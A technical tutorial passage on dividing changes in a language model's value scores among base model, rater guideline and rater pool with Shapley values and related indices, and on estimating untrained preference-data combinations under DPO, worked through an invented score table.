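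With $n$ players in the set $N$, the Shapley value of switch $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the conditional effect of switch $i$ when the developer has already made the switches in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those switches come before $i$. The formula therefore averages a factor's contribution over every order, and with three factors there are six:

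| Order of switching | Base model | Guideline | Rater pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, guideline, pool | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Base, pool, guideline | 20 | −10 | 16 |
| Guideline, base, pool | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Guideline, pool, base | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Pool, base, guideline | 32 | −10 | 4 |
| Pool, guideline, base | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **19** | **1** | **6** |

Each row adds up to 26, and so do the averages.

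### The axioms

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four axioms that only this rule satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole change.
- Symmetry: two switches get equal shares if they always add the same amount to any coalition that contains neither.
- Nullity: a switch that never changes the score gets zero.
- Linearity: if the score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares for those scores.

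Linearity is the most questioned Shapley axiom, but adding games has a clear meaning for value scores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that such addition often has no clear meaning, and quote a game theory textbook that calls the requirement "mathematically convenient". A value score, however, is usually an average over test prompts. Linearity guarantees that a developer who divides the change on each prompt separately and averages the results will get the same shares as from dividing the change in the average score.

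If we give up efficiency, we can use other rules, such as the Banzhaf value, which gives equal weight to every coalition the switch could join. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other values. The Banzhaf value is (10 + 0 + 6 − 10)/4 = 1.5 points for the guideline, 19.5 for the base model and 6.5 for the pool. These equal the main effects from the full factorial analysis. They add up to 27.5, so dividing the change by main effects attributes 1.5 points too many. The Banzhaf and Shapley values differ little with three factors but could differ considerably with eight, where the effect of making a switch first has a weight of 1/8 in the Shapley value and 1/128 in the Banzhaf value.

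A simpler rule, leave-one-out, takes the target and undoes one switch at a time. It credits the base model with 46 − 30 = 16 points, the pool with 46 − 40 = 6 and the guideline with 46 − 56 = −10. These add up to 12.

### Splitting the change into interaction terms

The eight scores also allow a finer breakdown, with a term for each switch and for each group of switches. The term for a group is whatever remains of its worth after subtracting the terms for all smaller groups within it:

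| Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 − 20 | 20 |
| Guideline | 30 − 20 | 10 |
| Rater pool | 24 − 20 | 4 |
| Base model and guideline | 20 − 20 − 10 | −10 |
| Base model and rater pool | 36 − 20 − 4 | 12 |
| Guideline and rater pool | 10 − 10 − 4 | −4 |
| All three | 26 − (20 + 10 + 4 − 10 + 12 − 4) | −6 |
| Total | | 26 |

Mathematicians call this calculation the Möbius transform. Writing $m(T)$ for the term that belongs to group $T$, we get the Shapley value by dividing each term equally among the factors in it:

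$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

- Base model: 20 − 10/2 + 12/2 − 6/3 = 19
- Guideline: 10 − 10/2 − 4/2 − 6/3 = 1
- Rater pool: 4 + 12/2 − 4/2 − 6/3 = 6

The 12 points for base model and pool are split equally because the Shapley calculation treats all orders of switching alike. These points appear only when the developer makes the later of the two switches. The base model comes later in half of the orders and the pool in the other half, so each gets 6. The equal split is not evidence that the base model and the raters contributed equally to the 12 points, and the eight scores cannot provide such evidence.

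Game theorists have a separate measure for pairs, the Shapley interaction index. *GRALIS* (2026) gives it in terms of the same breakdown:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T \ni i,j} \frac{m(T)}{|T|-1}.$$

Each pair gets its own interaction term plus half of the three-way term. This gives −10 − 3 = −13 for base model and guideline, 12 − 3 = 9 for base model and pool, and −4 − 3 = −7 for guideline and pool. With three two-level factors, these values equal the average interactions from the full factorial analysis before halving.

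Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the individual Shapley values already add up to the whole change. These interaction indices come on top of that total, so it would be wrong to present the two sets as a single account. Two other indices do add up to the whole change. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the single effects unchanged and assigns higher-order terms to the pairs. Faith-Shap fits single and pairwise terms to the worth of every coalition as closely as possible while matching the total exactly.

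| Division | Base | Guideline | Pool | Base and guideline | Base and pool | Guideline and pool | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction terms | 20 | 10 | 4 | −10 | 12 | −4 | −6 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 20 | 10 | 4 | −12 | 10 | −6 | |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 21 | 11 | 5 | −13 | 9 | −7 | |
| Shapley value | 19 | 1 | 6 | | | | |

All four rows add up to 26. Indices that stop at pairs are useful when there are dozens of players and thousands of possible terms. Three factors give only seven terms, and it seems better to publish all of them because anyone can then work out the other rows.

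### What a single share conceals

The guideline's share of 1 point is an average of conditional effects ranging from +10 to −10. For a developer who ships B2Y, both its sign and its size are wrong, because going back to guideline 1 would raise the score by 10 points.

A very different table could give the same Shapley values. If switching the base model always added 19 points, switching the guideline 1 and switching the rater pool 6, the values would again be 19, 1 and 6. The guideline would then make little difference with any combination of base model and rater pool.

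Random variation adds to the difficulty. Suppose each of the eight scores has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, which combines the assumed 3 points for datasets and 4 for seeds. With one model per cell, each Shapley value then has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Even with three fresh samples of raters and one model for each, the standard error is about 2.2 points, too large to distinguish a share of 1 point from zero.

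In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection to all Shapley values that depend on retraining. These values describe what a training procedure produces on average, so two models from the same procedure get the same attribution even if they behave differently. A developer therefore can't use them to explain one released model, including the quirks of its seed and raters.

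### The reference combination

In an ordinary game, a player can be absent. A developer can likewise train without a preference dataset, and in the game that Tamine and colleagues define for preference data, the empty coalition is the base model before any preference training. But every language model has a base, and every rater judges responses under some instructions. For these factors, "absent" can only mean "replaced by a particular alternative", and the shares depend on which alternative the developer picks.

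Suppose base model C is last month's version of B and scores the same as B with every guideline and pool. Comparing B2Y with C1X then leaves only 6 points to divide. The base model gets 0, the guideline −5 and the pool 11. B2Y is the same model as before, but its base model's share has fallen from the largest of the three to zero.

One way to avoid singling out a reference is to average over several. The eight models in the table have an average score of 35.75, so B2Y is 10.25 points above average. Taking each of the eight cells in turn as the reference and averaging the results gives the base model 9 points, the guideline −2 and the pool 3.25. The guideline's share is now negative because many of the eight references already contain base model B or pool Y, and guideline 2 helps less or does harm when combined with them. This is a sensible way to explain why B2Y differs from a typical model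 in the table, but it is of little use to a developer who started from A1X.

Reversing the comparison changes only the signs of the Shapley values, so going from B2Y back to A1X gives −19, −1 and −6. The interaction terms can change in other ways. Starting from B2Y, the single switches are −16 for the base model, +10 for the guideline and −6 for the pool, so a table of terms should be labelled with its starting point.

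Factors with more than two levels add to these choices. With three base models, two guidelines and three rater pools, there are 36 pairs of cells that differ in all three factors, and each pair has its own division of the joint effect. Game theorists have extended Shapley's approach to players with several levels of activity, as in *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018). That extension suits a factor with ordered levels, such as the number of raters per comparison. Three national rater pools have no such order, so the developer still has to choose which two to compare.

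### Who counts as a player

Dividing the factors differently also changes the shares. Suppose the developer treats the base model as two players, the pretrained network and its instruction tuning, and suppose switching one has no effect on the score unless the other is switched too. The eight models are the same as before, but every term that involved the base model now has one more member, so the guideline and the pool are each assigned a smaller part of it. The two halves of the base model get 9.2 points each, the pool gets 4.5, and the guideline gets 3.2, three times its previous share.

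Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem in explanations of individual predictions, where the players are the inputs to a model. Adding an input that duplicates another changes every input's share. They imagine two fairness audits of the same system that would produce different numbers because only one counts a harmless-looking copy of a sensitive attribute as a separate input.

The Owen value deals with this by averaging only over orders in which the members of a group appear consecutively, as *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains. If the two halves of the base model form a group, each gets 9.5, and the guideline and pool return to 1 and 6.

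But the developer must choose the groups. It could just as reasonably keep the base model on its own and group the guideline with the raters, since together they produce the labels. Four of the six orders keep those two adjacent, and averaging over these four gives 18 points to the base model, 1.5 to the guideline and 6.5 to the raters. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the grouping changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not comparable. If the base model's reported score falls from 19 points one year to 18 the next, the difference may only reflect a reorganisation that changed the grouping.

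### Putting the switches in order

The symmetry axiom gives every order the same weight, even when one of them is special. Frye and colleagues drop this axiom and let the analyst choose a weight for each order. The resulting asymmetric Shapley values still satisfy the other three axioms. If all the weight goes to the order base model, guideline, pool, their shares are 20, 0 and 6. If the analyst knows only that the base model comes first, the guideline and pool can follow in either order, and the shares are 20, −5 and 11. If the base model comes last, the shares are 16, 8 and 2.

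Frye and colleagues designed the method for cases where one input causes another. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but when they placed age, sex, race and native country before inputs such as marital status and occupation, sex had the largest value, because it helps predict many of the later inputs.

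That justification doesn't apply to the three factors here. A developer usually picks the base model first, but the choice doesn't cause the rater pool to be X or Y, and a factorial experiment sets each factor independently. Adding the factors in the order base, guideline, pool shows how much each decision added when the developer made it, but gives no reason to think that the later decisions mattered less.

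The base model does causally precede the responses it writes. In the earlier example with pool Y, where the base model's total effect was 32 points, switching the weights added 12 points on A's responses and 22 on B's. Switching the responses added 10 points with base model A and 20 with B. With the weights and the responses as the two players, the ordinary Shapley value averages each pair, giving 17 points to the weights and 15 to the responses. Switching the weights first gives 12 points to the weights and 20 to the responses.

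Even this differs from the method of Frye and colleagues, in which inputs the analyst has not yet fixed depend on those already fixed. The equivalent here would be to let B write its own responses as soon as the developer switches to B. The base model would then get all 32 points, which is the total effect, and the responses would get none.

### Dividing variance

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) defines a coalition's worth as the variance that its factors explain, which suits questions about the spread of scores across many models rather than the gap between two. The resulting shares are called Shapley effects. When the factors vary independently, each factor's share is its own variance component, plus half of each two-way component it belongs to and a third of the three-way component.

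If the eight cells of the invented table are equally common, the scores have a variance of about 125.

| | Own component (%) | Shapley effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.8 | 82.2 |
| Guideline | 0.4 | 6.0 |
| Rater pool | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| Interactions | 15.3 | |

Shapley effects are never negative, and opposing effects don't cancel out in them, so the guideline gets a larger share here than its small main effect would suggest. But Lewontin's objection to variance shares applies in full, because the shares would change if most models started from B.

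Owen and Prieur recommend Shapley values especially for correlated inputs, where ordinary analysis of variance fails. But if a company had always paired guideline 1 with pool X and guideline 2 with pool Y in its past models, the guideline and the pool would get identical Shapley effects, even if one of them had no influence. Crossing the factors in an experiment avoids this problem.

### The critics' case

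Kumar and colleagues mainly object that people use Shapley values to answer questions the values aren't suited to. They argue that a good explanation is contrastive, meaning that it gives the reason one thing happened instead of some particular alternative. Each term in the Shapley average is such a contrast, but it is unclear why anyone should want the average of these contrasts. A factor's large positive share also doesn't mean that more of that factor would help. The paper cites research in which many data scientists misunderstood plots of Shapley values and still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use.

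They add that equal shares can be uninformative. If a game is worth nothing until every player has joined, each player gets the same share, whatever its role. A value that appears only after all three switches would thus be attributed equally to the base model, the guideline and the raters, just as each of the two men would get half the credit for Lewontin's wall.

One of their other objections is much weaker for retraining. To explain a prediction, software often has to feed a model combinations of inputs that never occur together, and the model's answers may be meaningless. In a factorial experiment, the developer trains a model for every coalition. Some cells may be odd, such as one that gives raters a guideline in a language they read poorly, but each score is still measured on a model trained under those conditions.

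In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) question the worth function used by methods that price individual training examples by their contribution to a model's performance. Many details of the calculation have several defensible settings, and they varied these details one at a time. On a credit dataset, changing only how the calculation treats very small subsets of the data could shift the payment for the median example by about five times the average payment. They also show that a dishonest appraiser can, with little computation, search the defensible settings for the one that most favours a chosen group.

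With the three factors, every cell is a training run of normal size, so small subsets aren't a problem, but the choice of scale is. Diehl and Wilson note that squared error and its square root rank models identically but produce different payments. Percentages and log-odds also rank models identically but divide a change differently. In percentages, the base model, guideline and pool get 73, 4 and 23 percent of the change from A1X to B2Y. In log-odds, they get 70, 8 and 22 percent. If payments depended on the division, the guideline team would earn twice as much under log-odds. Anyone who has the eight scores can quickly calculate both divisions.

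Leave-one-out rankings depend less on the choice of scale, because every alternative is compared with the same finished model. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores changes the sizes of the effects but not the ranking of the factors.

### Credit, blame and decisions

The case for the Shapley value is strongest where people have to divide something by some rule anyway. Tamine and colleagues mention pricing datasets, rewarding the people who supply them and assigning responsibility for a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues value the Shapley rule for its uniqueness, which they think removes doubt about which method to use. Diehl and Wilson reply in effect that uniqueness isn't enough, because the axioms justify the rule only if the people affected accept them and agree on how to score the alternatives.

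Suppose three teams share a bonus for raising the score from 20 to 46. If the rule pays each team for what its change added at the time, the guideline team would earn 10 points' share of the bonus by going first and owe the same amount by going last, so the teams would put their effort into influencing the order. Shapley shares don't depend on the order, they add up to the whole bonus, and they give nothing to a team whose change never affects the score. These are good reasons to use them, provided that the teams agree on the reference, the players and the scale before anyone sees a score.

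Blame is harder to assign. If the rise toward personal choice is unwelcome, the guideline's Shapley value implies that it is to blame for 1 point of the rise, even though guideline 2 keeps the shipped model 10 points lower than it would otherwise be. An investigator who wants to know what made the outcome worse, or what would have prevented it, also needs to compare B1Y with B2Y.

The Shapley value divides the gap between two models, measured on a given scale, among a list of factors in the way the four axioms require. It does not predict the effect of any retraining. A developer deciding whether to keep guideline 2 should compare the two models it is choosing between. In the invented table, that comparison favours a different choice for base model A than for base model B.

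## Estimating untrained combinations from fewer runs

With three two-level factors, the Shapley calculation needs eight trained models, and each further factor doubles that number. The number of runs grows in the same way when a developer divides credit among several sources of preference data. With $n$ sources, $2^n - 1$ combinations contain at least one source, and each needs its own preference-training run, so nine sources take 511 runs.

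The alternative is to train a few models and calculate the rest. Tamine and colleagues found a way to do this for DPO and related methods with one run per source, so nine sources need nine runs instead of 511. Their result is exact only under an assumption that matters a great deal for comparisons between base models.

### Why the effects of preference data can add up

Let $d$ be the amount by which training raises the log-probability of response $y_1$ relative to response $y_2$. DPO's loss on this pair depends on the model only through $d$. If a share $p$ of raters prefer $y_1$, the average loss is

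$$-p\,\log\sigma(\beta d) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta d).$$

Its derivative with respect to $\beta d$ is $\sigma(\beta d) - p$, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\beta d) = p$, which means

$$d = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The starting model does not appear in this formula, so exact training adds $d$ to the difference in log-probability, whatever that difference was before training. Tamine and colleagues prove this for a family of methods that includes DPO and IPO (which uses a squared-error loss). *What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives a similar result without the usual assumption about how raters choose. At the optimum, DPO multiplies the starting model's probability for a response by a factor that depends only on how often that response appears in the data as preferred and as rejected.

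Now suppose a developer trains on source 1 and then uses the resulting model as the starting point for source 2. The log-probability difference changes by $d_1$ and then by $d_2$, and the order doesn't matter. Each $d_i$ can be read from a model trained on source $i$ alone. For any combination $S$ of sources, the developer can therefore score a response $y$ to prompt $x$ with

$$\hat s_S(x,y) = \log\pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log\pi_i(y \mid x) - \log\pi_0(y \mid x)\big],$$

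where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi_i$ the model trained on source $i$. This score equals the combined model's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, so it ranks responses exactly as the combined model would.

The proof assumes that each source has a finite and unique best set of shifts, but real data often violate this. If raters are unanimous about a pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as $d$ grows, so it has no finite optimum (IPO's loss does). If a source contains no comparisons for some prompt, its data don't determine the shifts for that prompt, which then depend on how the network generalises.

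### A two-source example

Suppose a base model gives a response favouring personal choice 20 percent of the time and one favouring family duty 80 percent of the time, and let $\beta$ be 1. In source 1, two thirds of raters prefer the personal-choice response, so exact DPO doubles its odds. In source 2, three quarters prefer it, which triples the odds.

| Training data | Odds of personal choice | Log-odds | Percentage |
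|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | −1.39 | 20 |
| Source 1 | 1/2 | −0.69 | 33 |
| Source 2 | 3/4 | −0.29 | 43 |
| Source 1, then source 2 | 3/2 | 0.41 | 60 |

The last row needs no training run, because it follows from multiplying the original odds by 2 and by 3.

Most developers would pool the two datasets and train once. With equally many ratings from each source, about 71 percent of the pooled ratings favour personal choice, and exact DPO would raise the model to 38 percent, instead of the 60 percent from training in sequence. The results differ because pooling averages the raters' opinions, while training in sequence adds their effects. The gap can be this large because both sources judge the same pair. Pooling would not average their opinions if each source covered its own prompts.

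### The test on nine sources

Real training stops before the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues tested how well the calculation works in practice. They split UltraFeedback into nine parts by prompt source, such as ShareGPT or TruthfulQA, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. They used small instruction-tuned models from the SmolLM, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5 families as base models and trained them with IPO.

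For each base model, they trained one combination of three sources, one of six and one of all nine, each in three orders. They then measured the log-probability gap between the better and the worse response on 512 held-out pairs, and compared models by the average absolute difference in these gaps. For comparison, they trained the same combination in the same order with three random seeds. Neither changing the order of the sources nor replacing the trained model with the calculated scores ever produced more than twice the difference between seeds. DPO gave a similar pattern on the two smallest models.

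These results are encouraging, but they compare the error only with retraining noise. For SmolLM, the largest difference between repeated trainings was 0.6 to 0.9 in the log-probability gap, depending on the combination. A difference of that size changes the odds of one response over the other by a factor of about 2, and an error twice as large changes them by a factor of 3 to 6. How serious such an error is depends on how far the data moved the model, which the ratio of error to retraining noise does not show. Averaging over several seeds also reduces retraining noise, but it would not remove a systematic error in the calculation.

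Tamine and colleagues also compared sequential with pooled training for SmolLM. The largest differences were 1.2 to 1.4 times the retraining noise, and the sequentially trained and pooled models ranked 1.3 to 3 percent of pairs differently. But the nine sources have different prompts and share one scoring system. Two national rater pools that disagree about the same responses are a harder case, closer to the example in which the procedures gave 60 and 38 percent.

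### Scores for fixed responses

The calculation scores existing responses but does not generate new ones. Generating a response requires a probability for each possible next word. Getting these probabilities from the calculated scores would require adding up the scores of every possible continuation after each word. Combining the single-source models' next-word probabilities gives a different answer because it does not account for those continuations.

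To estimate Shapley values, Tamine and colleagues therefore had each base model write 16 short responses per prompt. For every combination of sources, they picked the response with the highest calculated score and had three reward models rate it. The sources' Shapley values were broadly similar across the reward models, though ShareGPT and UltraChat stood out under one, UltraRM.

If none of the 16 responses defends family duty, no combination of sources can appear to promote it under this procedure. The developer could instead weight a much larger sample of the base model's responses by the calculated scores to estimate how often the combined model would defend family duty. But if the combined model differs greatly from the base model, a few responses would carry nearly all the weight.

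### What additivity assumes about base models

At the exact optimum, a dataset shifts the log-probability difference between two responses by the same amount from every starting point. If $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the differences in base models A and B, and datasets X and Y add $d_X$ and $d_Y$, the interaction is

$$(L_B + d_Y) - (L_B + d_X) - (L_A + d_Y) + (L_A + d_X) = 0,$$

whatever the data are. A developer who trains A on both datasets and calculates B's scores from A's shifts will therefore find no interaction on this scale. The finding would be an assumption, not a result.

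Tamine and colleagues did not take this step. They trained separate single-source models for each of the four base models, 36 in all. Such models can show whether a source shifts Qwen more than Llama. But their tests compare only models built from the same base, so they support adding up the sources' shifts within one base model but don't show whether those shifts carry over to another.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) offers some evidence that the effects of preference data have the same direction across models. The researchers selected preference pairs in which telling a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, made it favour the preferred response more strongly. Training on these pairs with DPO increased the trait in every model they tried, compared with training on random pairs. Additivity would also require the increases to be the same size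 in each model.

If shifts were equal, differences between base models would persist after training, as they did in several of the crossed experiments. Suppose base model B starts at 50 percent in the two-source example. Both sources together multiply the odds of A and B by 6, so A rises from 20 to 60 percent and B from 50 to 86 percent. B's odds are four times A's before and after training. The effects still don't add in percentage points, since the data raise A by 40 points and B by 36.

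A larger interaction can appear when a value score covers many different responses. Suppose some responses that favour personal choice are tactful and others are blunt. Training triples the weight of the tactful ones, halves the weight of the blunt ones and leaves the family-duty responses unchanged. Both base models start with 20 percent in favour of personal choice:

| | Tactful | Blunt | Family duty | Personal choice after training |
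|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 18% | 2% | 80% | 41% |
| Base model B | 2% | 18% | 80% | 16% |

The same data raise A's score and lower B's, even though they change each response's weight by the same factor in both models. This reversal would appear on any scale. The value score can therefore show a strong interaction even when individual responses show none.

### When a network cannot make the required shift

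Exact training also assumes that a model can adjust each response separately, which a real network can't do because one set of weights produces all its responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then produces the closest shifts the network can express, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often in the data. Near the start of training, the shifts a network can express depend on the base model's weights, so two base models can change differently when trained on the same data.

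Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 1 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The model starts with equal probabilities and has a single adjustable weight, which raises the probability of $a$ as it lowers that of $b$. Nearly all the comparisons are between $a$ and $c$, and raters correctly prefer $a$, so training makes $b$, the best response, less likely. If the data compare only $a$ and $c$, and $\beta$ is 1, the probability of $b$ falls from 33 to 9 percent.

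In a second hypothetical model, a single weight raises $a$ and $b$ together, so the same labels would increase its probability of $b$ from 33 to 42 percent. Both models fit the comparisons between $a$ and $c$ perfectly, but the labels change the probability of $b$ in opposite directions. A larger network can adjust its responses more freely, but even a large one links responses that raters might want to separate.

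### When guideline and raters produce one set of labels

Estimating a combination by adding up its sources works best when each source is a separate dataset. For example, a company that collects data from six national rater pools using the same guideline could estimate all 63 possible combinations of pools from six models.

A guideline produces labels only when raters apply it, so each dataset comes from a guideline version and a rater pool together. Two guidelines and two pools give four datasets, and replacing one dataset with another is a different operation from adding one to another. Each dataset already needs its own model, so the method saves no training runs unless the developer reuses shifts from another base model, which assumes that the base model and the data don't interact.

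Suppose 60 percent of pool X and 80 percent of pool Y prefer the personal-choice response under guideline 1. Guideline 2 contains a rule, and under it 70 percent of both pools prefer that response. A developer who lacked pool Y's labels under guideline 2 might predict them by adding the two separate changes in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{80}{20} + \ln\frac{70}{30} - \ln\frac{60}{40} = 1.83.$$

This corresponds to 86 percent, but the true figure is 70. Training on pool X's labels under guideline 2 and then on pool Y's labels under guideline 1 would not help, because neither dataset shows how pool Y applies the rule.

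If training were exact, the raters' log-odds for a given pair of responses, divided by $\beta$, would show any interaction between guideline and pool before anyone trained a model. Collecting all four sets of labels on the same responses is therefore better than extrapolating from three.

### Other shortcuts

The table compares the main alternatives for nine sources. Some reduce the number of models to train, while others replace each training run with a method that uses less compute.

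| Method | Training runs | What it approximates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding single-source models | 9 | Sequential training on any combination | Interactions between sources in log-probability |
| Sampling 20 orders | Up to 139 | The Shapley values | Combinations that no sampled order includes |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 1 | Each example's contribution to that run | What the model would have become with other data |
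| FreeShap | None | Classifiers fine-tuned on each subset | Text generation |
| Regression on a subset of combinations | 9 or more | Average effects | Interactions left out of the equation |
| Small stand-in models | 511 small ones | The small model's response to the data | Differences between the small and large models |

**Sampling orders.** A random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate of the Shapley values. Every combination along a sampled order still needs its own model, unless the developer calculates that combination's scores from single-source models. With only three factors, sampling doesn't reduce the number of models much. In the invented table, the order "base model, guideline, pool" and its reverse require six of the eight models and give shares of 18, 3 and 5 points, compared with the true 19, 1 and 6. One of the two omitted models, B1Y, has the highest score in the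 table.

**In-Run Data Shapley.** Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by following a single run. At each step, training adjusts the weights using a batch of examples. The method estimates how the loss on a chosen validation text would have changed if that step had used only some of the batch. To a first approximation, an example $z$ contributes

$$-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t, z_{\text{val}})\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t, z)$$

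at step $t$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $w_t$ the current weights and $\nabla\ell$ the gradient of the loss. An example that moves the weights in a direction that also helps with the validation text lowers the loss. Adding up these contributions takes hardly more time than ordinary training. A more accurate version, which takes about twice as long as ordinary training, includes a term for how examples in a batch affect each other, so that near-duplicates share the credit.

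The method was developed for plain gradient descent and needs the validation text in advance. When Wang and colleagues removed the roughly 16 percent of pretraining text with negative contributions and retrained GPT-2, it reached the same test loss in about 25 percent fewer steps. This supports using the scores to clean data. But every estimate starts from weights that the full dataset produced, so the scores don't show what model training without some of the data would have produced. Scores from a run that used only pool Y's labels also can't show the effect of pool X's.

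**FreeShap** (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Helpful or Harmful Data?*) replaces fine-tuning with kernel regression, which predicts a new text's label from the labels of similar training texts. Two texts count as similar if they affect the pretrained model's weights in similar ways. FreeShap computes these similarities once and reuses them for every subset of the data. On four text-classification tasks, its Shapley values had correlations of 0.57 to 0.84 with estimates from actual fine-tuning of BERT, so even the highest correlation left about 30 percent of the variance unexplained.

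FreeShap could suit an experiment like the one by Kern and colleagues, who trained hate-speech classifiers on labels from different task layouts. The similarities depend only on the texts and the base model, so a researcher could replace one group's labels with another's with almost no extra computation. The method does not yet extend to text generation, so researchers can't use it for most questions about a chatbot's values.

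**Regression on partial designs.** Researchers can also train models on some of the combinations and fit an equation that predicts the score from the inputs used. "Datamodels" do this for individual training examples and can require thousands of models. For a factorial experiment, this is the same as the fractional design, and any interaction left out of the equation distorts the predictions.

A developer could run the whole factorial experiment on a small model and assume that a large one would respond similarly. Wang and colleagues warn that this measures the data's contribution to a different learning process. The small model is also a different base model, and base model is one of the three factors here, so relying on it assumes that base model and data don't interact.

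Training only a reward model on each set of labels takes less compute than also training a language model with PPO. It shows which responses get high rewards under those labels, but not how likely the language model is to write them. The developer could add the reward divided by $\beta$ to the base model's log-probability, following the idealised formula for preference training, but this again assumes additivity.

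### Training some of the predicted cells

The only direct test of a prediction is to train the model in question. Suppose a developer has trained B1X, A2X, A1Y and B2Y from the invented table and fits an equation with only main effects. It predicts the other four cells as follows:

| Cell | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1X | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| A2Y | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B1Y | 40 | 56 | −16 |
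| B2X | 46 | 40 | 6 |

The equation fits the four trained models perfectly, so a developer can't detect its error for B1Y from their scores. A developer who checked only A2Y would conclude that the equation works.

Random variation limits which prediction errors a check can detect. If each trained model's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, each prediction here has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between a prediction and a newly trained model's score has a standard error of about 7. The 16-point error would probably stand out, but the 4- and 6-point errors would not.

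Predictions from one-factor-at-a-time experiments are much noisier. To predict B2Y's score, the developer adds the scores of B1X, A2X and A1Y, which each differ from A1X in one factor, and subtracts A1X's score twice. This prediction has a standard error of 13 points, compared with 5 for training B2Y once. With so few factors, it is better to train the missing model than to predict its score.

With many data sources, training everything is impossible, and a reasonable check has these steps:

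1. Before training any held-out combination, write down the predictions and the largest error that would be acceptable for the decision at hand.
2. Choose most of the held-out combinations at random. Add the one the developer most wants to ship, and one that combines sources with conflicting labels.
3. Train them by the procedure planned for the final model, which usually means pooling the data instead of training in sequence.
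4. Measure the value score on responses the new models write themselves, as well as on the fixed responses behind the predictions.
5. Compare the errors with both the retraining noise and the size of the effects. As a further comparison, calculate how well a simple guess would have done, such as the average score of the models already trained.

If ten randomly chosen combinations all pass, up to about a quarter of all combinations could fail, at 95 percent confidence. Ten checks are therefore enough to catch a method that often fails, but not to guarantee the prediction for one particular model. A developer who plans to release that model has to train it anyway, and should measure its values directly.
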